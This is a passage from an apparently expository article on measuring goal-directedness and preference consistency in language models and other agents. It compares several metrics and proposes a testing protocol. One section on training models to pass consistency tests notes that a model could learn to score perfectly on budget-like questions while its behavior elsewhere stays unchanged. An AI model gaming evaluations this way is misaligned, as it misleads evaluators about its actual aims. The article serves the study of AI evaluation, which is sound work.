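Other tests show that the form of the question matters too. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models moral dilemmas at six levels of severity, each in two orders. A single ranking of moral principles fitted the choices in 36 of the 60 resulting sets, but the models followed that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight sets. GPT-5.2's choices fitted a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, the most of any model.

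The forum post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* compares two ways of asking about value, choosing and pricing, using 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and two other models. Suppose a business has one sales lead with an 80% chance of a $300 job and another with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. The models tended to recommend calling the safer lead first but to put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists have known about this reversal in people for decades. An observer who puts both kinds of question into one graph gets a cycle, and has to treat a lead as one outcome when choosing and another when pricing. Asking only one kind of question hides the inconsistency but doesn't remove it, because someone who deploys the model may ask the other kind.

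### Harder tasks and larger models

So far the models have been answering short questions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, looked at longer reasoning and at tasks in which a model takes many actions. They wanted to know whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They split a model's error into two parts,

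error = bias² + variance,

where bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. They define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions).

Suppose two models each get 20% of their answers wrong on a set of yes-or-no questions. The first always fails the same fifth of the questions, so its answers never vary and its error-incoherence is 0. The second has a 20% chance of failing each question each time it is asked. With the usual squared-error formula, its bias² is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 0.16/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.8.

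Hägele and colleagues usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question. They tested models current in summer 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the long attempts, although they were about as accurate as the short ones.

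As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors overall on both. Combining several answers reduced the incoherence, as expected from the arithmetic of majorities, but Hägele and colleagues note that this may be impractical when an agent's actions are irreversible.

Error-incoherence compares repeated answers to one question with a known right answer, while the index compares choices from different menus and needs no right answer. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question has an error-incoherence of 0, but its choices across menus can still form cycles, even with no random variation. Variance on each menu also adds accidental arrows to the graph, so the splitting count will probably rise on long tasks even if the model's aims haven't changed.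 An evaluator who compares a model's scores on short questions and hour-long tasks may therefore mostly be measuring task length.

### Moving through a maze

Arghal and colleagues came close to directly testing which distinctions an observer can merge. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square on 300 grids, each between 7 and 15 squares wide. Some grids were empty and others were full mazes. The model could see the whole grid and chose one step at a time. The researchers ran each grid ten times and compared the model's moves with the shortest route.

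They then changed the grids in four ways that leave the difficulty the same: reflecting each grid, rotating it by 90 degrees, swapping its rows with its columns, and exchanging the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their performance measures, such as the share of moves that were optimal. This supports merging a grid with its mirror image and describing a move by whether it brings the model closer to the goal rather than by its compass direction.

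The evidence for merging situations is good but indirect, because it concerns average performance rather than individual moves. Suppose the model always goes north first when two routes are equally short. Rotating the grid would change which route the model takes but not how often it moves optimally. An observer who wants to merge two situations should also check that the model makes corresponding choices in them.

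Arghal and colleagues also tested whether an irrelevant object affected the model's behavior. In one kind of grid, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key. It succeeded every time. They then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

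A description that records only the distance to the goal would treat a step toward the useless key as a plain mistake, and it couldn't explain why the model tends to choose one of two equally short routes. The observer therefore has to keep "with the key" separate from "without the key". The model's tendency to move toward the key was weak. About 97% of moves were optimal on the grid with the key and no door, so steps toward the key made up only about 2% of all moves. If the observer ran that grid five times and took the majority, a habit that appears in 17% of runs would show up only about 4% of the time. Taking the majority removes weak preferences along with noise, so the observer should keep the raw frequencies as well.

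Some apparent contradictions came from mistaken beliefs. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction was about 75% accurate when it used activity from before the model began to reason. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so the model may have been heading for the goal based on an inaccurate representation of the grid. As with the traveler on the unmarked platform, the index can't detect this from choices alone.

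Difficulty also affected the model's moves here. On average, 97% were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest, although the task was always to reach the goal. A splitting count based on these moves would make the model look less goal-directed on large grids, when it may only have been less capable.

### Training a model to pass

If consistency is measurable, developers can train for it, and Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes doing so deliberately. A developer would have the model solve generated budget problems and penalize it by 1 minus its efficiency index. No human has to label the answers, because the penalty depends only on whether the answers are consistent with one another. Andrews suggests keeping the model in a single role for each batch of questions, counting contradictions between paraphrases as violations, and using a second model to search for problems that expose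 inconsistencies. Drawing prices at random also prevents exact ties, which can keep the efficiency index from detecting a violation.

The proposal includes no experiments, but related training has worked for another kind of model. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained Amazon's forecasting model Chronos-2 on the purchases of 50,000 simulated shoppers who never violated GARP, then used it to predict the choices of 154 real people, each of whom had faced 50 budgets. Training reduced the prediction error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over longer periods, even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP themselves. This shows that a model can learn the patterns of consistent behavior. It doesn't show that training gives a model consistent aims, because Chronos-2 predicts numbers and doesn't make choices of its own.

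Training of this kind could make the index useless as evidence. Suppose a developer penalizes a language model for violating GARP, and the model learns to spend an equal share of every budget on each good. These choices always satisfy GARP, because they maximize the product of the quantities. The model would score perfectly on anything that looks like a budget problem, but its behavior everywhere else could stay the same. Andrews makes the related point that a coherent model may have terrible goals, and so recommends using the penalties only alongside other training signals.

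Consistency scores are also less informative about behavior than their definition suggests, even for people who were not trained to pass the test. Aguiar and Kashaev found a correlation of only 0.46 between a person's efficiency index and how well their model predicted that person's choices. They also cite research from 2022 that found such indices depend heavily on the test's design. An evaluator should therefore ask whether developers trained the language model on similar questions, and should keep some menus and formats secret.

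### A protocol for testing a language model

The following procedure applies these lessons to a list of 20 outcomes. It adds to the earlier checks against chance and doesn't replace them.

1. Fix everything in advance. Write down the outcomes, the features that may divide them, the model's exact version, its temperature and reasoning setting, and the role it will play. Choose outcomes that differ clearly from one another.
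2. Write five versions of each question that mean the same thing, and have someone else check that they do.
3. Ask every version in both orders, in a fresh conversation each time. This gives ten answers for each of the 190 pairs, or 1,900 questions. Also vary the labels, so that a preference for the letter A can't pass for a preference between outcomes.
4. Draw an arrow only if at least nine of the ten answers agree, and otherwise record a tie. Keep the raw counts.
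5. Compute the splitting count for each wording separately and for all of them together. If the model is consistent within every wording but not across them, the wording is acting as a context.
6. Run the whole test at least five times with new wordings, and report the score with an error bar.
7. Put the same outcomes into realistic tasks of similar length and difficulty, where the model has to act and not just state a preference. Report that score separately.

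The rule in the fourth step is strict because a false arrow does more harm than a missing one. If a model has a real preference but answers against it 5% of the time, independently each time, the evaluator draws the right arrow for about 91% of pairs and almost never draws a wrong one. A model that always picks the first option gives five answers each way, so it produces only ties.

But the rule can make a random agent look consistent. An agent that flips a coin for every answer will give nine or ten matching answers for only about 2% of pairs. With 20 options, that is about four arrows, which will almost never form a cycle, so the agent will usually score 1. The evaluator must therefore report the share of pairs with an arrow next to the score. The random agents used for comparison should flip a coin once for each pair and keep that answer, so that they produce as many arrows as a model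 with settled preferences.

Suppose the five runs need 3, 2, 2, 1 and 3 splits. The average is 2.2, so the average score is 1 − 2.2/19, or 0.88. If the runs are independent, the usual formula for small samples gives a 95% interval from about 0.83 to 0.94. A second model that averages 0.91 would not be clearly more consistent. Resampling the answers from a single run takes less compute but gives a misleading interval. A pair with nine matching answers out of ten loses its arrow in about a quarter of the resamples, and having fewer arrows makes the model look more consistent than it is.

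## Comparing the index with other measures of goal-directedness

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Other researchers have defined goal-directedness differently, and applying their measures and the index to the same cases shows where the results disagree. Several of these measures build on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. As MacDermott and colleagues explain it, we are justified in saying that a system has a goal when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

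### How well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Entropy here means randomness. For a known utility function, the calculation has three steps:

1. For every average utility an agent could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. If there is only one decision, this policy takes each action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more often.
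2. Find the value of β that best predicts what the agent really does.
3. Subtract how well random guessing would have predicted it.

In symbols, with natural logarithms,

MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(action)] − log(1 / number of actions),

added up over all the agent's decisions.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, smells which side the cheese is on, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 80%, for an average log probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. Any system scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect.

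If the goal is unknown, the observer picks target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and takes the highest MEG that any utility function over those variables gives. The result depends heavily on which variables the observer picks. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, as in Shah's construction. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. The score can also change when the observer records a target in finer detail instead of as yes or no. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a goal. A low score may only mean that the observer left out the variable the agent is optimizing.

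### Coarsening the target

In their theorem on pseudo-terminal goals, MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a later outcome T only through an earlier outcome S, its MEG toward S is at least as high as its MEG toward T. For example, if a student's study habits affect next week's exam result only through what the student knows tomorrow, the student must look at least as goal-directed toward that knowledge as toward the result.

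We can prove this by taking any utility function over T and giving each value of S the average utility that follows from it. Every policy then has the same average utility under both functions, so utility functions over S allow every prediction that utility functions over T do, and possibly others.

The theorem also covers coarser descriptions, because the block an outcome belongs to depends only on the outcome. Merging blocks can therefore never raise MEG. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum when the target is the agent's own actions, and every policy gets 0 when everything is in one block. Between these extremes, an observer can find the highest MEG that any admissible description gives for each number of blocks, which produces a graded measure related to the index.

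Suppose the taxi traveler starts in each of the three cities equally often, makes one decision, and can stay or go to either of the other two. The maximum MEG is then log 3, or about 1.10.

| Policy | MEG with three cities | Highest MEG with two blocks | Splitting-count score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to San Jose | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Leave Berkeley for San Francisco, otherwise stay | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
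| Never move | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MEG ranks the three policies in the same order as the index, but it adds information about the second policy. When the three cities are kept separate, the best prediction is that the traveler ends up in San Francisco two-thirds of the time and in San Jose one-third. Merging San Francisco and San Jose into "not Berkeley" lowers MEG only from 0.46 to 0.41, so most of what the observer can predict comes from the traveler's dislike of Berkeley.

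This approach also handles occasional mistakes well, since one odd choice among hundreds barely changes the best prediction. But the observer has to search for the best description at each size, so the same search must be run on random agents for comparison. MEG also can't be calculated from a record of choices alone, because the observer has to be able to run other policies in the same environment. In large environments, the calculation may be too slow.

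### Drawing goals at random

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera compare two ways of producing a policy. One picks a policy at random. The other, uniform reward sampling, draws every reward at random between −1 and 1 and then picks a policy that is optimal for those rewards. The goal-directedness of a policy π is

G(π) = P(π from random rewards) / P(π from random choice).

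For the traveler, suppose the rewards depend only on the final city. Each city is equally likely to have the highest reward, so "always go to San Jose" is optimal a third of the time. There are 3³ = 27 policies, so random choice produces it 1/27 of the time, and G = 9. The other two policies in the table have G = 0, because they are optimal only if some cities have exactly equal rewards. Xu and Rivera also suggest sampling policies that are nearly optimal, which would give such policies a G above 0.

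If every trip between two cities has its own reward instead, all 27 policies are equally likely to be optimal, and each has G = 1. Here too, when the description is fine enough, the measure no longer distinguishes a commuter from someone who moves around senselessly.

Xu and Rivera prefer simple goals, which they define as sparse ones. Uniform sparsity sampling gives a reward to only a few randomly chosen transitions and zero or almost zero to the rest. This resembles a coarse description, because nearly all transitions share one block. Comparing sparse rewards with ordinary ones is therefore close to asking how coarse a goal could explain the policy.

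Listing all possible rewards is impractical, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess how a policy was produced. If the classifier gives probability p that the policy came from random rewards, and the two sources are equally common, then G = p/(1 − p). They tried this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state forever. Goal-directed policies did this less and also tended to visit states with more ways out.

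Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) and others from a single random token, which stood in for a sparse reward. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activity could also distinguish the two kinds of training in models fine-tuned on a different set of problems. It therefore detected something about how the models were trained, but the experiment didn't test whether sparse training had given them goals.

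### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. A device follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent chooses whatever best serves a goal. Each possibility starts at 50%, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities according to how well each explains the behavior.

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four balloons. Each move by a device depended on its previous move and the contents of the square in front. The agents headed for one of the balloons and took the best step toward it with a fixed probability.

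| Behavior | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | 300 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 were enough | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The detour gave stronger evidence than the straight path because it was longer and the balloon was hard to reach. The odds in the last row are less informative than they look because they compare two poor explanations. Guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would have predicted the random moves better than either explanation did.

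Xu and Rivera's ratio is a special case of this method. If the devices are all possible policies, each equally likely, and the agents are optimal for random rewards, then the odds in favor of an agent equal G.

The triangle also followed a wall by turning whenever it met one. Orseau and colleagues' method strongly favored the device explanation, though they note that an observer might be tempted to say the triangle wanted to avoid walls. The index does not test whether a simple rule could explain the behavior instead. If the labels are "blocked by a wall" and "free to move", the triangle always chooses the second over the first and scores 1. However, Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals, all of them balloons, so "avoid walls" was not among the goals they tested.

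### Allowing for ability

An agent can want something and be bad at getting it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that were off by about 10%. It could measure each block any number of times. The researchers also had it separately estimate one block's height, and used its errors there to simulate how tall its towers should have been. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's real ones 16 cm, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

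Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All eight models measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell far short of what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a lasting trait and not just a reaction to one prompt.

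This method needs a goal stated in the prompt and a task that divides into parts. It can't find goals that nobody gave the model, and those may matter most for safety. The index can be used to look for such goals, but it doesn't separate them from ability, a problem that Arghal and colleagues also raise for behavioral measures. An observer could combine the two approaches by drawing an arrow to a rejected outcome only if the agent has shown in a separate test that it can bring that outcome about. The graph leaves out Alice's trip for a similar reason, because it was never a real option for her.

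### Groups that act as one agent

An observer also has to decide what counts as one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses causal abstraction to find agents made of several smaller ones. A simple model is an abstraction of a detailed one if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Changing something in the detailed model and then simplifying should give the same result as simplifying first and then making the corresponding change.

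Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is a common learning system with two parts. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part tries to maximize reward. For a problem with a single decision, they prove that a simpler model with one reward-maximizing agent is a valid abstraction of the two.

They count something as an agent if it responds rationally to some utility function in every context. Everything meets this definition if the utility function is constant, much as all behavior is consistent if all outcomes are put in a single block. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its way of choosing changes between at least two contexts. They also prove that components whose rules never change can't form a non-trivial agent at a higher level, provided the simple model keeps every distinction among the inputs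 to the decision.

How a group makes decisions can determine whether it acts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on pollution levels, then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with predicting no change, this method's error was 89% smaller under median voting and 9% larger when a random citizen decided for each country.

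The index can be applied to groups too. Suppose three friends have these rankings:

- home, Rome, mountaineering
- Rome, mountaineering, home
- mountaineering, home, Rome

By majority vote, they choose home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home, the same choices Maurice makes. Each friend scores 1, but the group scores 0.5.

### Five cases under three measures

The index, MEG and uniform reward sampling all work from outcomes, so they are easy to compare directly. The following cases are small enough to calculate by hand.

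- A rock lies on the ground and has no options.
- A thermostat can heat or cool. The room is either too cold or too warm, and the thermostat always brings it near 20°C.
- A lookup table gives a fixed answer for every pair of three options. Someone filled it in by flipping coins.
- A promise-keeper has a book and gives it to Ann after promising it to Ann, and to Bob after promising it to Bob.
- A wasp flies into a trap baited with sugar water when the alternative is open air without food. When the choice is between an empty trap and a flower with nectar, it goes to the flower.

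The wasp example comes from the forum post *Goal-directedness*, which uses it to illustrate how a goal differs from competence. If an observer sees only the baited trap, "the wasp wants to be trapped" predicts the wasp's behavior better than "the wasp wants sugar". Offering the wasp the empty trap distinguishes between the two explanations.

| Case | How the observer labels outcomes | Index score | MEG per decision | G |
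|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | By place | 1 (no arrows) | 0 | 1 |
| Thermostat | Near 20°C or not | 1 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Lookup table, if it has no cycle | By option | 1 | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| Lookup table, if it has a cycle | By option | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Promise-keeper | Who has the book | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promise-keeper | Promise kept or broken | 1 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Wasp | Trapped or free | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wasp | Sugar or no sugar | 1 | 0.69 | 2 |

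Except for the rock, the three measures give the highest and lowest scores to the same cases. Changing the labels moves the promise-keeper and the wasp from the bottom of every scale to the top. In these cases the choice of description matters far more than the choice of measure, which fits Abel and colleagues' argument that agency depends on a frame. MacDermott and colleagues make a related point about agents that follow instructions. The observer has to include the instruction in the target to see how goal-directed such an agent is, just as the promise has to be part of the outcome here.

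The rock gets a perfect index score because its graph, like the twitching robot's, has no arrows. The observer therefore has to report the number of arrows too. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a similar "cheese-craving stone", for which doing nothing is as good as any other strategy. MEG avoids the problem by giving 0 to a system that can't affect the outcome. G = 1 means there is no evidence either way.

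G has a correction for chance built in, while the index needs a separate one. A lookup table for three options filled in by coin flips has no cycle 75% of the time, and it then gets a perfect index score of 1. Its G is 1.33, which is 1 divided by 0.75. When every pair of options is compared, G for a consistent agent always equals 1 divided by the chance that coin flips would produce consistent choices. With ten options, that G is about 9.7 million, while the index score is still 1.

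MEG has no such correction for the choice of utility function. Over the 45 pairs of ten options, a consistent agent's total MEG is 45 log 2, or 31.2, while log G is only 16.1. The difference of 15.1 is log 10!, the information needed to pick one ranking out of all the possible ones, which G accounts for and MEG does not. MacDermott and colleagues recognize that utility functions can overfit, and mention penalizing complex ones as an alternative to restricting the variables.

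The thermostat gets the same scores as a mouse that always finds the cheese. Orseau and colleagues say that it can be described by either a rule or a goal, because "start heating when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. Suppose someone swaps the wires so that the heating signal cools the room. The thermostat still sends the heating signal when the room is cold, which now moves the temperature further from 20°C. The observer gets an arrow in each direction, and the score falls from 1 to 0. A mouse in a maze with rearranged paths would soon learn to go the other way. Jørgensen and colleagues similarly require a non-trivial agent to change its way of choosing with the context.

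### A chess program that blunders

Chess is a harder test because the goal is obvious and the player is imperfect. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) defines a blunder as a move that gives up a forced win or a forced draw. Researchers can identify blunders with tablebases, which list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces.

Suppose an observer collects 1,000 positions in which a program has one winning move and one move that throws the win away. The program plays the winning move 990 times. Its choices create arrows in both directions between "winning" and "not winning", so k = 1 and, with two labels, the score is 0. MEG gives a much more sensible result, 0.64 out of a possible 0.69. The Houtman–Maks index, the largest share of choices that are consistent with one another, is 99%.

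Strong programs make such mistakes. *Impartial Games* (2022) shows a position from a game against Stockfish 12 in which Leela Chess Zero overlooked a forced checkmate in five moves. By contrast, a program that deliberately and flawlessly lost every game would correctly get a perfect index score, because losing would be its goal.

A defender of the index can reply that the observer drew the wrong arrows, because a program that can't find a checkmate isn't choosing to give it up. Following the method of Everitt and colleagues, the observer could first test whether the program can find the winning move when that is its only task, and leave out the positions where it can't. The remaining blunders would be better evidence that the program has a goal other than winning.

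The observer should also check that the labels match the distinctions the program makes. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses 200,000 artificial positions without pawns to test whether Leela Chess Zero gives a position and its mirror image the same evaluation. The two are equivalent under the rules of chess. If a program evaluates them differently, giving them the same label may make a gap in its knowledge look like a contradiction in its aims.

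*Goal-directedness* describes a hypothetical program called Shallow Green that treats its two knights as different pieces. It has memorized how to win certain endings, but can fail to recognize one when the wrong knight is on the board. An observer could describe it as a poor chess player or as an expert at a slightly different game in which the knights aren't interchangeable. Its behavior may become consistent if the description of outcomes distinguishes between the knights. The splitting count is the number of extra distinctions needed, but it doesn't show whether Shallow Green has a strange goal or is making mistakes.

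### Simplicity, indifference or competence

A coarse description can fit an agent's behavior because the agent has a goal, but also because it follows a simple rule, like the triangle that turned at walls, or cares about almost nothing, like the robot that wanders among 999 places but never drives off the cliff. With the labels "bottom of the cliff" and "elsewhere", the robot scores 1 on the index. If it can go to any of the 1,000 places at each step, its MEG is only log(1000/999), or 0.001, out of a possible 6.9, because knowing that it avoids the cliff hardly helps to predict where it will go.

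MacDermott and colleagues found the same tendency in a small grid world when they enlarged an agent's goal region from one square to four. MEG toward the agent's true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would have done well. When the utility function was unknown, MEG stayed between 32 and 35, because the agent kept heading for the nearest part of the region and a narrower goal than its real one explained its behavior better. MEG is higher for goals that are hard to reach, while the index favors descriptions with few distinctions. The two criteria often conflict, since the broadest goals are usually the easiest to reach.

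The check against chance removes much of this problem. A robot that chose among all 1,000 places at random would avoid the cliff on 100 steps in a row about 90% of the time, so the cautious robot's perfect score is hardly better than chance. The observer could get better evidence by offering menus on which half the options lead over the cliff.

The strongest defense of the index relies on menus of this kind. Suppose the observer fixes two labels in advance and puts the agent in 20 different situations, each with one option leading to each label. A random agent would choose the same label every time with probability 2/2²⁰, or about one in 500,000. Suppose also that the action needed to reach the first label varies between situations, and that the observer sometimes changes what an action does and lets the agent find out. An agent following a rule such as "turn at walls" or "heat when cold"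 would then reach different labels in different situations. An agent that still reaches the same kind of outcome every time is goal-directed in Grace's sense.

Under these conditions, the index also requires fewer assumptions than the other measures, because the observer doesn't need a distribution of possible rewards, a list of possible devices or a goal stated in the prompt. Two people can check the result by hand, and any remaining cycle shows them which outcomes to investigate. But the index still can't separate incompetence from inconsistency, since an agent that fails to reach its goal in three of the 20 situations creates the same arrows as one that changed its mind. This may not matter much for capable systems on easy tasks. On hard tasks, the observer should report MEG and a separate test of ability alongside the index.
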